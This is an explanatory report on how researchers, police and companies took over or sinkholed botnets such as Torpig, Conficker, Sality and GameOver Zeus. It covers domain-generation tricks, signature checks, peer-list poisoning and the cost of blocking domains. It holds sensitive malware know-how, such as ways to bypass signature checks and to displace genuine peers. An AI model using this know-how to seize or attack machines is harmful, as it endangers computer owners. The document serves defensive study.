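# Botnet takeovers and police sinkholing as precedents for seizing distributed software agents

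## How a botnet is commanded and what it means to capture one

A botnet is a set of programs that run on other people's computers and carry out the orders of one distant person or group, the operator. Each program is called a bot, and the computer it infects is commonly called one too. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal bank details and flood websites with traffic until they fail. Leder, Werner and Martini, in *Proactive Botnet Countermeasures*, put the size of a single botnet in 2009 at thousands to millions of machines. The owners typically don't know their machines are infected, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted of a botnet it helped to disrupt in 2026. Researchers, police, companies and rival criminals have all taken botnets away from their operators, often while the bots went on running. An outsider's options, short of destroying the bots, depend on how orders reach them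 and what each bot checks before carrying out an order.

Many bots, called loaders, do little except fetch and install other malicious programs. Qakbot began around 2007 as a tool for stealing bank details and later became, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* (2023), mainly a distribution network for other malware. Sality, a botnet first seen in 2003, could only install payloads. CrowdStrike, which led the operation against it, lists password stealers, spam tools and attack software among those payloads in *Peer Pressure* (2026). Anyone who can command a loader can put almost any program on the machine, so a loader is more valuable to capture than a bot that only sends spam. A loader also leaves more malware behind after it is cut off. In *Identification and Disruption of QakBot Infrastructure* (2023), the US agencies CISA and the FBI warned that cutting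 Qakbot off did not remove the malware it had already delivered.

### Three designs

Bots receive orders and updates, and send back reports, through a command channel. They find this channel through a meeting point, which may be an IP address, a domain name or a list of other bots.

The oldest botnet design has a central server. In botnets built on Internet Relay Chat, an early chat system, every bot stays connected and the server sends an order to all of them at once. In botnets built on web traffic, each bot asks for orders at intervals, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary browsing. Either way, shutting down that one server ends the operator's control. Leder and colleagues add that this works only if the botnet has a central server, someone knows where it is, and the hosting company cooperates. Some hosting companies ignore complaints, or move the server elsewhere under pressure.

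Operators can hide the central server behind layers of relays. Qakbot had three tiers, and the server at the top controlled every bot. The first tier consisted of infected computers that the operators had turned into relays by installing an extra software module. CISA and the FBI counted 853 of these relays in 63 countries in June 2023. The other two tiers ran on rented servers, according to an FBI warrant application quoted in Help Net Security's *The removal of Qakbot from infected computers is just the first step*. An ordinary bot connected only to the first tier, where the relays changed often, so losing one did the operators little harm.

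A peer-to-peer botnet needs no central server. Each bot keeps a list of other bots, its peers, and passes orders along to them. Ordinary methods fail on this design because there is no single server from which to divert the bots, as The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* explains. But the design has a weakness, which Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues point out in *SoK*, a 2013 comparison of peer-to-peer botnets. Bots must cooperate with strangers, because a secure way of proving who belongs would require a central authority, which the design exists to avoid. In practice, only three of the eight peer-to-peer families they compared had no central servers, and the rest kept some for jobs such as collecting stolen data.

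### One bot's day

Some bots find their server by its domain name, a readable address such as example.com. Companies called registrars sell these names for a few dollars a year, and whoever holds a name decides which server it points to.

When an infected computer starts up, the bot looks for its meeting point. If the program contained one fixed domain name, a registrar could suspend that name and cut off every bot, so many operators have the bot compute a list of names from the date. All the bots compute the same list, and each tries the names in order until a server replies in the right form, then treats that server as genuine. The operator needs only one name on the list but must make sure nobody else holds an earlier one. The security company Symantec describes names the operator has not yet registered as "up for grabs".

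Once a bot finds a server, it checks in by sending an identifier, some facts about the computer and whatever it has stolen since the last check-in. The time between check-ins varies a good deal. Bots in Torpig, a password-stealing botnet that researchers took over in 2009, reported every twenty minutes (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009, *Your Botnet is My Botnet*). The server may simply acknowledge the report, or it may send back an order (mail this spam, attack that site), new settings, or an update, which is a new program for the bot to run.

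At this point some bots run whatever they have received. Others first check a digital signature, a mathematical proof that the file came from the holder of a particular secret key. Conficker, a worm that infected several million Windows computers from late 2008, did this with every update. Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, reconstructed the steps for its first version:

1. The operator computes a hash of the update, a short number that comes out differently if anyone alters the file.
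2. The operator encrypts the hash with the secret key and attaches the result to the file.
3. The bot, which carries only the matching public key, decrypts the attachment and recovers the hash.
4. The bot computes the hash of the file for itself and compares the two. If they differ, it discards the file.

Anyone who reads the bot's code can find the public key, but that key can only check signatures, not make them. Leder and Werner judged that attacking this procedure was too hard to be worthwhile.

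Botnet operators sometimes relied on encryption when they needed to sign their orders. Eleven of the twelve botnet variants that Rossow and colleagues examined encrypted their messages, but this did not keep outsiders out for long, because a bot has to be able to read its own traffic, and an analyst with a copy of the bot can recover the method and the keys. Nine of the twelve signed their orders. The other three (Storm, Waledac and Miner) were open to orders from outsiders, whether or not they encrypted their messages.

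### Five acts

*So You Want to Take Over a Botnet* (Dittrich, 2012) ranks what outsiders do to botnets by force, from passive observation up to wiping the bot from every machine. Leder and colleagues sort these actions by the part under attack: the addressing that leads bots to a server, the commands themselves, or flaws in the software. To judge what a captor has gained, it helps to separate five acts by what each requires and what the operator loses.

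| Act | What the captor must hold | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | A copy of the bot and an understanding of its protocol | Secrecy |
| Isolation | Every meeting point the bots can still use | Contact with the bots |
| Command capture | A route to the bots; if they check signatures, also the signing key or control servers that can issue signed orders | Sole authority over the bots |
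| Ordered removal | Command capture, and a "remove" order or an update function | The bots |
| Host capture | A way into the computer itself | The computer |

Watching is nearly always possible. A new bot has to be able to join the network from a strange machine, so the program must contain everything needed to join, and an analyst can copy that into a fake bot. How much the fake bot sees is another matter. On one day in November 2012 Rossow and colleagues measured the larger of the two Sality networks by two methods. A crawler, which asks each bot for its list of peers and then asks those peers in turn, found 22,351 addresses. A sensor, which gets itself onto the bots' lists and waits for them to call, logged 912,090. Most infected computers sit behind firewalls or home routers that let calls out but not in, and a crawler cannot reach those. (Addresses overstate the number of machines somewhat,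 since one computer may use several in a day.)

Isolation usually involves a sinkhole, a server run by the captor that the bots contact instead of the operator's. The captor can redirect the bots by buying a domain name on their list, getting a registrar or a court to hand one over, or, in a peer-to-peer botnet, overwriting the lists of peers. The sinkhole often has to answer in the botnet's own protocol, because a bot that gets no proper reply will try the next meeting point. One overlooked meeting point can therefore undo the work. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation hit all four of the Glassworm botnet's command channels at once in May 2026. The captor can also cut the links between peers without replacing them. Rossow and colleagues regard that as a last resort, since the captor then loses contact with the bots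 too and has no log from which to warn the machines' owners. In both cases, the bots and anything they have installed stay on the machines.

In command capture, the bots run the captor's orders as if the operator had sent them. If the bots don't check their orders, the captor only needs to control the meeting point. Leder and colleagues report that anyone who registered the right domain names could send arbitrary commands to the Kraken botnet. If the bots check signatures, the captor needs the signing key or control of the servers on which the operator prepares orders. The operator can still command the bots if the old command channel works, so a captor who wants sole control must also isolate the bots from that channel.

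Ordered removal is one use of command capture. It deserves its own name because it leaves the captor with nothing to command once the bots have deleted themselves. Some bots have a built-in removal order. For others, the captor sends a removal tool disguised as an update, as police broadly did with Emotet and Qakbot. The captor may also need legal permission to order removal. Dittrich recounts that in the 2011 Coreflood case, a US court let the FBI send the bots a "stop" order but required the computer owner's permission for "remove".

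In host capture, the captor breaks into the infected computer through a flaw in the operating system or in the bot's own code, then removes the bot or shuts it out. In the fullest form, the captor also runs its own program in the bot's place. Signature checks do not prevent this, because the captor does not need the bot to accept anything. The risk to the computer is higher than with the other acts, since an exploit that does not quite fit the system can crash it. Malware writers know about the danger from rivals, and Leder and Werner describe it as common for malware to close the hole through which it entered. Conficker blocked further attacks through the Windows flaw it had used, but one version inspected each blocked attack to see whether it came from another copy of Conficker. If it did, that version fetched the copy on offer as a possible update, but still checked its signature.

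### An invented botnet of 1,000 bots

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 bots. Once an hour, each bot looks up the same domain name and reports to whatever server it finds there. All orders come as updates, and a bot runs an update only if it carries the operator's valid signature. Suppose the operator then forgets to renew the domain name.

Someone buys the domain name, and within an hour every bot whose computer is switched on reports to the buyer, who can count the machines, record where they are and warn their owners. The operator can no longer reach any of them. For the price of the domain, the buyer has achieved watching and isolation, but not command capture. If the buyer sends out a removal tool, all 1,000 bots will reject it because it lacks the operator's signature. As a partial exception, the buyer can resend a genuine signed update if nothing in it marks it as old. Rossow and colleagues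 found this gap in Nugache, Zeus and the first version of ZeroAccess. But the buyer can only repeat the operator's past updates, which are unlikely to include anything useful to a defender.

Suppose instead that a thief copies the signing key while the operator keeps the name. The thief can now write an update that every bot would run, but cannot deliver it, because the bots still call the operator's server. The key helps only with those of the five acts that also require something else. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the key alone would be much more useful, since anyone can join and pass a validly signed order to the neighbours. If the thief gets the name as well, both command capture and ordered removal become possible. A police raid on the operator's own servers may yield both the key and the name, and Rossow and colleagues suggest this as a way to clean up botnets whose orders nobody can forge.

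A third outsider has neither the name nor the key but knows of a flaw in Windows that 600 of the 1,000 computers still have. On those 600, this intruder can do all five things. The simplest is to delete the bot. The intruder could also block the operator's domain name, or replace the bot's public key with their own so that the bot would reject the former operator's updates and run the intruder's. The operator keeps control of the other 400. The intruder first has to find the vulnerable machines, and the buyer of the name could help because a sinkhole's log lists infected computers.

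Conficker came close to being this botnet. Its early versions computed a new list of names every day, and a coalition of defenders registered those names in advance and pointed them at sinkholes. The defenders could then watch the bots and keep the operators from using the names, but they couldn't issue an update because they did not have the key. To make the bots harder to isolate, the operators released versions that generated 50,000 names a day, which Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated would cost at least $91.3 million a year to register at market prices. The operators also added a peer-to-peer channel, and SRI International found that the bots then no longer depended on the generated names to obtain signed updates.

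## Taking over the meeting point: the Torpig botnet in 2009

Torpig was an easier target than Conficker. Its bots also found their server through domain names computed from the date, but they accepted any reply in the right format, even without a signature. In January 2009, most of the names they would need over the next three weeks were still unregistered, and a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara bought some of them. For ten days the bots reported to the group's server. The operators then replaced the bots' software using a second program on the same machines, one the researchers had not taken over.

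### Two programs on each machine

Torpig spread through hacked websites. Its operators altered pages on legitimate sites so that a visitor's browser fetched attack code. If the attack worked, the browser downloaded an installer for Mebroot, a rootkit (a program that hides deep in the system). Mebroot overwrote the master boot record, the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts. It therefore ran before Windows did, and most antivirus tools missed it.

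Stone-Gross and colleagues describe Mebroot as a loader that could install other programs and later remove them, but did no harm by itself. During the study, its server sent out three modules that together made up Torpig. Mebroot inserted them into parts of Windows and into 29 other programs, including browsers and mail software. From inside a browser, Torpig could copy a password before the browser encrypted it.

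Each infected machine thus had two command channels, and the operators had protected them very differently.

| | Mebroot | Torpig |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Installs and updates other programs | Steals data |
| Contacts its server | Every two hours | Every twenty minutes |
| Encryption | Custom scheme, with no public tool to break it in 2009 | Simple scrambling, broken in late 2008 |
| Who held the server, 25 January to 4 February 2009 | The operators | The researchers |

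Torpig's scrambling was weak even by the standards of the time. The key was the bot's identifier, which the bot sent unscrambled in the same message.

### Buying the names

To find its server, a Torpig bot worked through a fixed sequence:

1. It computed a name from the week and the year, which stayed the same for seven days, and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz, in that order.
2. If no server at those addresses gave a proper answer, it computed a second name that changed daily and tried the same three endings.
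3. If that failed too, it tried three fixed names from its settings file.

Kemmerer (2013), one of the researchers, says in his lecture slides *How to Steal a Botnet and What Can Happen When You Do* that the bots ran this search at every twenty-minute check-in. Nothing in the computation was secret or random, so anyone who had reverse-engineered the program could work out the domain names for any future week.

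The operators usually registered the weekly .com name, and sometimes the .net name as a backup, but they often did so late. The researchers found that the .com and .net names for the three weeks from 25 January to 15 February were free, and bought all six. At the usual price of $5 to $10 a year each, the names would have cost $30 to $60, not counting the servers. The operators already held the .biz names, but the bots tried those only after the .com and .net names.

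The researchers worried that the criminals would retaliate by flooding the servers with traffic, according to Kemmerer's slides. They also expected well-meaning complaints, because a server that collects stolen passwords looks the same from outside whoever runs it. So they rented space from two hosting companies with a reputation for ignoring complaints, and bought the domain names through two different registrars.

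The researchers switched the server on early, on 19 January, and 359 infected machines contacted it immediately, almost a week before any bot should have been looking for its domain names. The clocks on these machines were probably wrong.

### Ten days as the operators' server

The rest of the bots arrived on 25 January. The researchers' two principles were to run the captured botnet in a way that minimised harm to victims and the targets of any attacks, and to collect enough information for the affected people and institutions to be warned and helped.

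Under the first principle, the researchers could not leave the bots' reports unanswered, because a bot that received no valid reply would have moved on to the .biz name and delivered its stolen data to the criminals. Their server therefore answered every report with the shortest message in Torpig's protocol, a plain acknowledgement, and the bot reported again twenty minutes later with more data.

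The protocol allowed a second kind of reply, a new settings file, which told the bot how often to report, which backup servers to use and which bank websites to attack. Torpig bots did not check who had sent the file, so the researchers could have achieved command capture, at least over those settings. They could have sent a blank file, which might have stopped the attacks on banks. They decided against it because they could not predict what a change would do on, for example, a hospital server. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up article, gives the same reason for not sending a command to uninstall the malware. It is unclear how feasible that was, because the 2009 paper describes only the two replies, and Mebroot, rather than Torpig, installed and removed programs.

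On 31 January, an abuse complaint led to the suspension of the researchers' .com domain. Torpig's operators had given the bots a list of fallback domains to survive such suspensions, so when .com failed, the bots tried .net, which the researchers also controlled. The researchers continued collecting data through the .net domain until they got the .com domain reinstated.

The researchers took over only part of the criminals' system. The bots kept their old settings, which directed them to a separate server run by the criminals for fake bank forms. When a victim visited one of about 300 targeted websites, Torpig could insert a form asking for card details into the genuine page, while the browser still showed the correct address and padlock. The researchers left those settings alone, so the forms presumably kept appearing. The botnet also kept growing, because the hacked websites were still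 infecting visitors. The researchers estimate that 49,294 machines joined during the takeover.

### What the bots sent

The server recorded nearly 70 GB of traffic. In ten days it received 1,660 credit and debit card numbers and the login details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. PayPal had the most accounts, with 1,770. Thirty of the card numbers came from one victim, who worked from home for a call centre and had been typing in customers' numbers. In all, the bots sent 297,962 unique username and password pairs from 52,540 machines.

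The researchers took black-market prices from a 2008 Symantec report, which listed $10 to $1,000 for a bank account and 10 cents to $25 for a card. At those prices, the stolen accounts and cards were worth between about $83,000 and $8.3 million. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate of income, but even the low end is more than a thousand times what the domain names cost.

The criminals may also have been selling access to the data. Each copy of Torpig attached one of twelve labels to everything it stole, though all the copies behaved alike. Stone-Gross and colleagues think the labels most likely marked different customers, in which case the ten-day takeover cut off twelve customers at once.

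Returning the data was slow. Kemmerer noted in his slides that a stranger cannot ring a bank and offer it a list of its customers' passwords, so the group needed introductions. These came largely through the FBI and the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, which links police and companies. Finding the right person at one registrar took several days. The cooperation with police and internet providers also led registrars to suspend the Torpig domain names that the criminals held at the time.

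### Counting machines and counting addresses

Most estimates of a botnet's size are based on the number of internet addresses its bots connect from. Researchers could check that method with Torpig because each bot also sent an identifier computed from the model and serial number of the computer's hard disk.

The researchers saw 180,835 different identifiers between 25 January and 4 February. This count was slightly low, because in 2,079 cases the same identifier arrived with conflicting details, such as two versions of Windows, and so probably belonged to more than one machine. Counting each distinct combination of identifier, Windows version, language and Torpig version gave 182,914. The researchers then subtracted 40 machines whose identifiers matched the standard disks of virtual machines, which malware analysts often use, and 74 that sent requests no real bot would send, leaving 182,800.

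Over the same ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, 6.8 times the number of machines. Internet providers often lend customers an address for a short time and then give them another. One infected machine used 694 addresses in the ten days. Because some providers change addresses much more often than others, the error also distorts comparisons between countries:

| Country | Machines | Addresses | Addresses per machine |
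|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54,627 | 158,209 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 46,508 | 383,077 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 24,413 | 325,816 | 13.4 |

By addresses, Italy looks like the worst-infected country and the United States comes a distant third. By machines, the United States comes first.

Counting addresses can also undercount machines, because computers in an office or a home often share one public address. In the Torpig data, 9,336 machines on private networks appeared behind only 2,753 addresses. Over ten days, though, address changes raised the count far more than sharing lowered it. There were only 1.3% fewer machines than addresses over an hour, because few machines change address in that time, but 36.5% fewer over a day.

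The number of IP addresses seen in an hour is a fair measure of how many bots are online, but the total over several weeks is a poor guide to how many machines are infected. The median number of Torpig bots online at once was 49,272, just over a quarter of the 182,800 machines seen. An operator who wants to flood a website can use only the bots that are online, while someone who has to warn the victims needs the count of all infected machines.

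Infected computers are harder to count when bots send no such identifier, as Conficker shows. In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran had logged 4.7 million addresses for its first version and 6.7 million for its second by late January 2009. But in early February they put the active addresses at under 1 million and under 3 million, and they thought the figures in the press were probably too high. Another estimate put 5 to 13 million infected computers behind about 6 million addresses a year after the outbreak, so the computers may have outnumbered the addresses. That estimate appears in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security. Torpig's ratio of 6.8 can't be used to convert Conficker's addresses into computers, because the ratio depends on how long the count lasts and which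 countries the machines are in. The number of machines behind Sality's one-day count of addresses is uncertain for the same reason.

### How the operators took the machines back

On 4 February Mebroot's server sent out a new version of Torpig that computed domain names differently. The researchers had domain names for another eleven days, but the updated bots no longer looked for them.

The group's takeover could not have prevented this, because it cut Torpig off from its server but left Mebroot, the program underneath, checking its own server for updates every two hours. In the terms of the previous section, the researchers had isolated one program and not the machine. To hold the bots longer, they would also have needed to control Mebroot's channel. Mebroot also used date-generated domain names, but Stone-Gross and colleagues report that the criminals controlled those names tightly, and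 nobody had published a way to defeat its encryption.

Because Mebroot checked in every two hours, the operators could have ended the takeover on its first day, but they took ten days. Kemmerer calls this delay the biggest question about the episode, and the researchers never found an explanation. The ten days are therefore weak evidence of how long such a capture can last against an attentive operator.

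Some months later the operators switched Torpig to Mebroot's communication protocol, whose much stronger encryption made it harder to imitate Torpig's server. Stone-Gross and colleagues could not tell whether this was a response to their work or a routine update. In November 2009 about 50,000 infected machines were online at once, roughly as many as during the takeover.

### Conficker: too many names to buy

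Torpig's operators could have protected themselves by buying their domain names earlier. Conficker's operators instead made it impractical for anyone else to buy their domain names.

Defenders already knew that buying domain names indefinitely gets expensive. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered domain names ahead of the operators of Srizbi, a large spam botnet. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control when FireEye could no longer fund the registrations.

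Conficker's first two versions each computed 250 domain names a day, and the lists did not overlap. By January 2009 a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, initially with its own money. At $5 to $10 a name, that would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million a year. Others began to contribute, but the approach still looked "fundamentally unsustainable", according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), an account by a security specialist at ICANN, which coordinates the domain-name system.

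Then the third version, Conficker C, raised the number to 50,000 a day. Stone-Gross and colleagues reached their estimate of the cost as follows:

- 50,000 names × 365 days = 18.25 million names a year
- at $5 each: $91.3 million
- at $10 each: $182.5 million

The operators made this hundredfold change with a small edit to their program, and they still had to buy only the few domain names they meant to use.

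Nobody ever paid that bill. The registries, which sit behind the registrars, keep the master list of names for each ending, such as .com or .fr, and can mark a name as unavailable. On 3 February 2009, while the Santa Barbara group still held Torpig, ICANN, the FBI, security researchers and the registries for the main endings met in Atlanta. The registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block Conficker's names themselves, and ICANN waived its fees. The defence now depended on everyone's cooperation rather than on the market price of names. The defenders got that cooperation for Conficker's first two versions, which used eight endings between them. They had been nervous about China's registry, but it agreed quickly.

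Conficker C spread its domain names over 110 top-level domains, nearly all of them country domains. The coalition, by then called the Conficker Working Group, had less than three weeks before the bots would start using the new lists on 1 April. Researchers ran the bots' algorithm ahead of time and sent each registry the names under its domain. By late 2009 this had become routine. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes monthly lists covering several months ahead, and automatic checks that each name was blocked before the date the bots would use it.

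Some of the computed names already belonged to somebody. Millions of bots were due to contact one such domain, owned by Southwest Airlines, on 13 March. The airline redirected it to one of the group's sinkholes the day after a security company published a warning. The defenders had to investigate each such case, and they occasionally shut down an innocent site and had to restore it. Some country registries refused to act without a court order, which was a problem because the list changed every day. A few replied that blocking the names would break their own country's rules.

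### How much a gap in the blocking matters

The harm from missing a name depends on how the bots search. A bot running one of the first two versions went through its whole list of 250 names several times a day, so one unblocked name was enough to reach nearly every such bot that was online. On 10 and 17 March, human error left two names unregistered, and the operators used them to move more machines to Conficker C. The Rendon Group puts the total that moved at nearly a million.

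Conficker C's bots worked differently. Each tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, chosen at random, as Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) found in *Conficker C Analysis*. If the operators held a single unblocked name, any one bot would have about a 1% chance of finding it that day. The larger danger was a registry that did not take part. The algorithm distributed names evenly over 116 endings (a few countries had more than one), which gives about 430 names per ending per day. If the operators bought all 430, and each bot made its full 500 tries, the share of bots reached in one day would be

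1 − (1 − 430/50,000)^500 ≈ 99%.

At $5 to $10 a name, that would cost them $2,150 to $4,300. A single registry that did not take part could therefore undo the work of the other 109.

This helps to explain why people who worked on the same effort judged it so differently. Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the coalition had kept the botnet from its author. Zeigast judges Conficker C more harshly in *Conficker Sinkhole*, slides from an organisation that ran sinkholes for the coalition, and counts anything less than complete blocking as failure. The interviewees have good grounds for their view of the first two versions, which had infected by far the most machines and, as far as anyone could see, received no further orders after March. Zeigast seems to be right about Conficker C. All of its names were blocked on 1 April and nothing happened, but about a week later the operators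 installed a spam program and fake antivirus software through the bots' peer-to-peer channel, which did not depend on the blocked names.

### Why nobody could command Conficker

Millions of Conficker bots sent requests to the coalition's sinkholes for a file to run, and the sinkholes sent none. The defenders had captured the meeting point far more thoroughly than the Santa Barbara group had, but they had less power over the bots.

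The reason was that Conficker bots checked for a signature on each file. A Torpig bot treated any server as genuine if it used the right protocol, which anyone could learn by studying the program. A Conficker bot checked the file itself, regardless of which server sent it. Porras and colleagues found that it ran a download only after verifying a signature made with a 4,096-bit key, and that the same check applied to every update route, including the peer-to-peer channel. A defender without the signing key could offer the bots a working removal tool, but they would have rejected it.

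Conficker's second version computed the hash for this check with MD6, a method published only weeks before. The published code contained a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets oversized input spill into neighbouring memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control of the program. An attacker who could exploit the flaw would have bypassed the signature, because the bot had to process a file before it could reject it. Porras and colleagues confirmed that the mistake was present in Conficker but found no way to use it to take over the machines. The operators corrected it in Conficker C with the fix that MD6's designers had released.

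Several people inside and outside the coalition still told the Rendon Group that a hijacking was possible. They thought some experts and governments could do it with considerable effort. None of the defenders tried it on the public's infected computers, which would also have raised legal problems.

The remaining option was to clean the machines one owner at a time, which the coalition regarded as its greatest failure. Many owners ran pirated copies of Windows or never installed updates, and the number of machines infected with Conficker's first two versions levelled off in the millions. As long as those bots kept looking for signed orders, the registries had to keep blocking the domain names. By the time of the Rendon Group's study, some country registries had already said they would stop doing so for Conficker C.

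## Isolating bots that cannot be commanded: peer-to-peer botnets

Conficker's operators got past the blocked domain names because its bots could also pass signed files directly to one another. A botnet that works only in this way has no domain names for a registrar to block and no central server to raid. CrowdStrike describes the design as "long considered a shield against disruption", and analysts of such botnets had reasons to think so. In *Sality*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, Falliere (2011) pointed out that taking down the Sality botnet's servers would mean taking down every infected computer that other bots could contact. Falliere also found no way for a single impostor to seriously harm the network.

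The long lives of these botnets are weaker evidence that they resist takeover than they look, since a botnet may survive for years only because nobody has seriously tried to take it over. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer families that Rossow and colleagues compared in 2013, yet they found it fairly easy to sinkhole.

### Replacing a bot's list of peers

To isolate a peer-to-peer bot, a captor makes all the genuine entries in the bot's peer list useless and usually puts sinkholes in their place. The difficulty depends on the botnet's rules for adding and dropping entries.

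Kelihos, a spam botnet that appeared in late 2010, had weak rules for managing peer lists. Its bots preferred the most recently active peers, and an outsider could replace a bot's list in a single step by sending it a new one. Researchers did this to the first version in September 2011 and to the second in March 2012. They could reach only the minority of bots that accepted incoming connections, but those bots passed the false entries on to the rest. When Rossow and colleagues crawled the third version in November 2012, only 1,877 of the 15,017 addresses they found responded. The operators rebuilt Kelihos after each takeover. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* puts the fifth and last generation at about 40,000 infected machines. The US Department of Justice took over that generation in April 2017 with CrowdStrike's help.

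GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that stole bank details, was harder to isolate because its bots had a second way to find the operator. Rossow and colleagues counted about 140,000 of its bots in one day from the identifiers the bots sent. A captor could overwrite up to ten entries in a bot's peer list with one message, but a bot that had received no update for seven days would try a set of fixed addresses and then look for a new peer list at one of 1,000 domain names computed each week. A fake update would not prevent this, because the bots checked signatures. Rewriting the peer lists alone would have held the bots for little more than a week, so the 2014 operation had to take the lists and the fallback domains together.

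### How Sality's bots chose their peers

Sality had no fallback domains, but its rules for peers were much stricter. It began in 2003 as a virus that infected program files, and its operator added the peer-to-peer network in about 2008. By 2011 it had two separate networks, known as versions 3 and 4, with nearly the same rules.

Each bot kept a list of up to 1,000 "super peers", infected computers that others could call directly. It also held a download list, which gave the web addresses of programs to fetch and run. Falliere reconstructed what a version 3 bot did every 40 minutes:

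1. It called every super peer on its list and compared download lists. If one of the two had a newer list, the other took it after checking the operator's signature.
2. It raised a super peer's score by one for a correct answer and lowered it by one for a wrong answer or none.
3. If it knew fewer than 980 super peers, it asked for another. The super peer sent back one entry, picked at random from those to which it had itself given a score above zero.
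4. At the end of the round, it dropped any super peer whose score had fallen to −30, provided the list held at least 500 entries.

An outsider could get onto these lists quite easily. Any computer that could accept incoming connections and answered in the right protocol could announce itself as a super peer. It started with a score of zero, so one correct answer was enough for a bot to begin recommending it to other bots. Rossow and colleagues used this method to place their own machines on many bots' lists.

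Removing the genuine super peers was much harder. A new entry could displace an old one only if the old one's score was negative, and a reliable super peer built up a large positive score. At 36 checks a day, a super peer that answered every check for a week would have a score of 252. Even if it then went silent, it would take 282 failed checks, or nearly eight days, to reach −30, and a genuine super peer would normally keep answering. LookingGlass Cyber Solutions (2015), a security company, also noted in its slides on Sality that the score made it harder to insert fake peers.

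Rossow and colleagues found one way around the score. When a super peer announced a new port (the number that identifies which program on a computer a message is for), the bot replaced the old port with the new one. An attacker could therefore forge an announcement from a genuine super peer and give a wrong port. The entry stayed on the list with its high score, but the bot's messages no longer reached the super peer. Falliere had seen the replacement rule as a protection, because it stopped an impostor from filling a list with many entries for one address.

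The forged announcement had to reach the bot as an unrequested message, which the firewalls and home routers in front of most infected computers would block. Rossow and colleagues found no way to remove high-scoring peers from the peer lists on those computers and called Sality's design "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

### The operation of 31 August 2026

Tillmann Werner, who co-wrote the study, worked for CrowdStrike. Thirteen years later, the company did what the study had found no way to do. CrowdStrike says it began with the super peers because they carried the other bots' traffic. It invalidated the genuine entries in their lists during the bots' regular checks, then inserted its own sinkholes into the emptied lists.

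CrowdStrike could not contact the machines behind firewalls, so it waited for them to contact its sinkholes. When a machine did so during its 40-minute round, the exchange wiped its peer list. CrowdStrike does not say what the sinkhole sent to cause this, which is the step missing from the 2013 study. The Record reports that Werner told Reuters CrowdStrike had never carried out a more complex takeover and that it required a lot of reverse-engineering.

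Firewalls had made these machines hard to isolate, but once the machines were cut off, the firewalls helped keep them that way. The operator could not contact them either, and they had no genuine peers left to contact. Rossow and colleagues had already concluded that such machines could stay cut off forever if they had no backup channel.

A captor has a less secure hold on super peers than on other bots. When Rossow and colleagues emptied the peer list of a single reachable bot, it soon recovered because other bots still had its address and contacted it. CrowdStrike therefore had to cut the links throughout the network. But the operator can also contact super peers directly. In the protocol Falliere described, a super peer accepts a newer signed download list from any machine that contacts it, so an operator who had saved some addresses could try them one at a time. CrowdStrike states that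 the operator can no longer communicate with the infected machines, but does not explain how it prevented this direct contact.

Infected files could also reconnect machines to the botnet, because Sality copied a bot's current peer list into every file it infected, and a new bot started from that copy. A file infected before the operation, on an old USB stick for example, could therefore start a bot that knew only genuine super peers. Falliere found that a bot with an empty peer list stopped infecting files. If that was still true in 2026, putting sinkholes on the lists instead of emptying them let the virus keep spreading, although newly infected files would then carry the sinkholes' addresses.

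Bots that already had a download list could still fetch payloads from the addresses on it, so police also acted against those addresses at the same time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes seizures of domains in the United States and action by Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania against others hosted in Europe.

Programs that Sality had already installed kept running. Rossow and colleagues had warned that any such program able to download and run other software could undo a sinkholing. The reverse happened with Torpig, where the loader restored the program that researchers had captured. CrowdStrike advises owners to remove the remaining malware but does not say whether any of it could reconnect a machine to the operator.

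### How much of this others confirm

The Justice Department confirms that CrowdStrike and its partners carried out a peer-to-peer sinkhole operation. Europol, the European Union's police cooperation agency, said the operation isolated the machines and made the command channel inoperable, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). But both bodies took part in the operation or supported it, and neither said how many bots it cut off.

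Falliere's work is the best independent check on the technical account because it describes the same 40-minute round, scores and super peers, and dates from fifteen years before the operation. The 2013 study matches Falliere's work but is less independent because Werner helped write it. Neither can show how many bots CrowdStrike reached.

CrowdStrike's statement that "all" infected machines now contact its sinkholes is probably too strong, and "all the machines that were active" would be safer. The company published the statement the day after the operation. A computer that was switched off during those hours could not have contacted a sinkhole, and a machine behind a firewall does so only after another peer has passed on the sinkhole's address. Rossow and colleagues let their fake peers circulate for three weeks before measuring the network. CrowdStrike may also have placed its sinkholes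 well in advance, but its account gives no dates for that.

### Could the captors have given orders?

Sality bots checked the operator's signature on a download list but not the identity of the peer that delivered it. CrowdStrike could therefore join the network, become a popular super peer and cut out the other super peers, but it could not write a download list that any bot would accept. It also could not resend an old list, because the signed part of each list included a sequence number and bots ignored any list that was no newer than their own.

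Version 4's signature checks almost certainly ruled out command capture. Its bots used a 2,048-bit key to check signatures on both the programs and the list of addresses. The captors would have needed the operator's secret key, and neither CrowdStrike nor the Justice Department mentions having it. The authorities announced no arrests, so there is no sign that they had seized the operator's computers.

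Version 3 is a less clear case because, in the variants that Falliere examined, the bots checked the signature on the download list but not on the programs they downloaded. Anyone who took over one of the listed addresses could put a different program there, and the bots would run it. The downloads were usually encrypted, but every copy of the virus contained the key. Falliere warned that a government or a rival gang could take control of the whole network this way.

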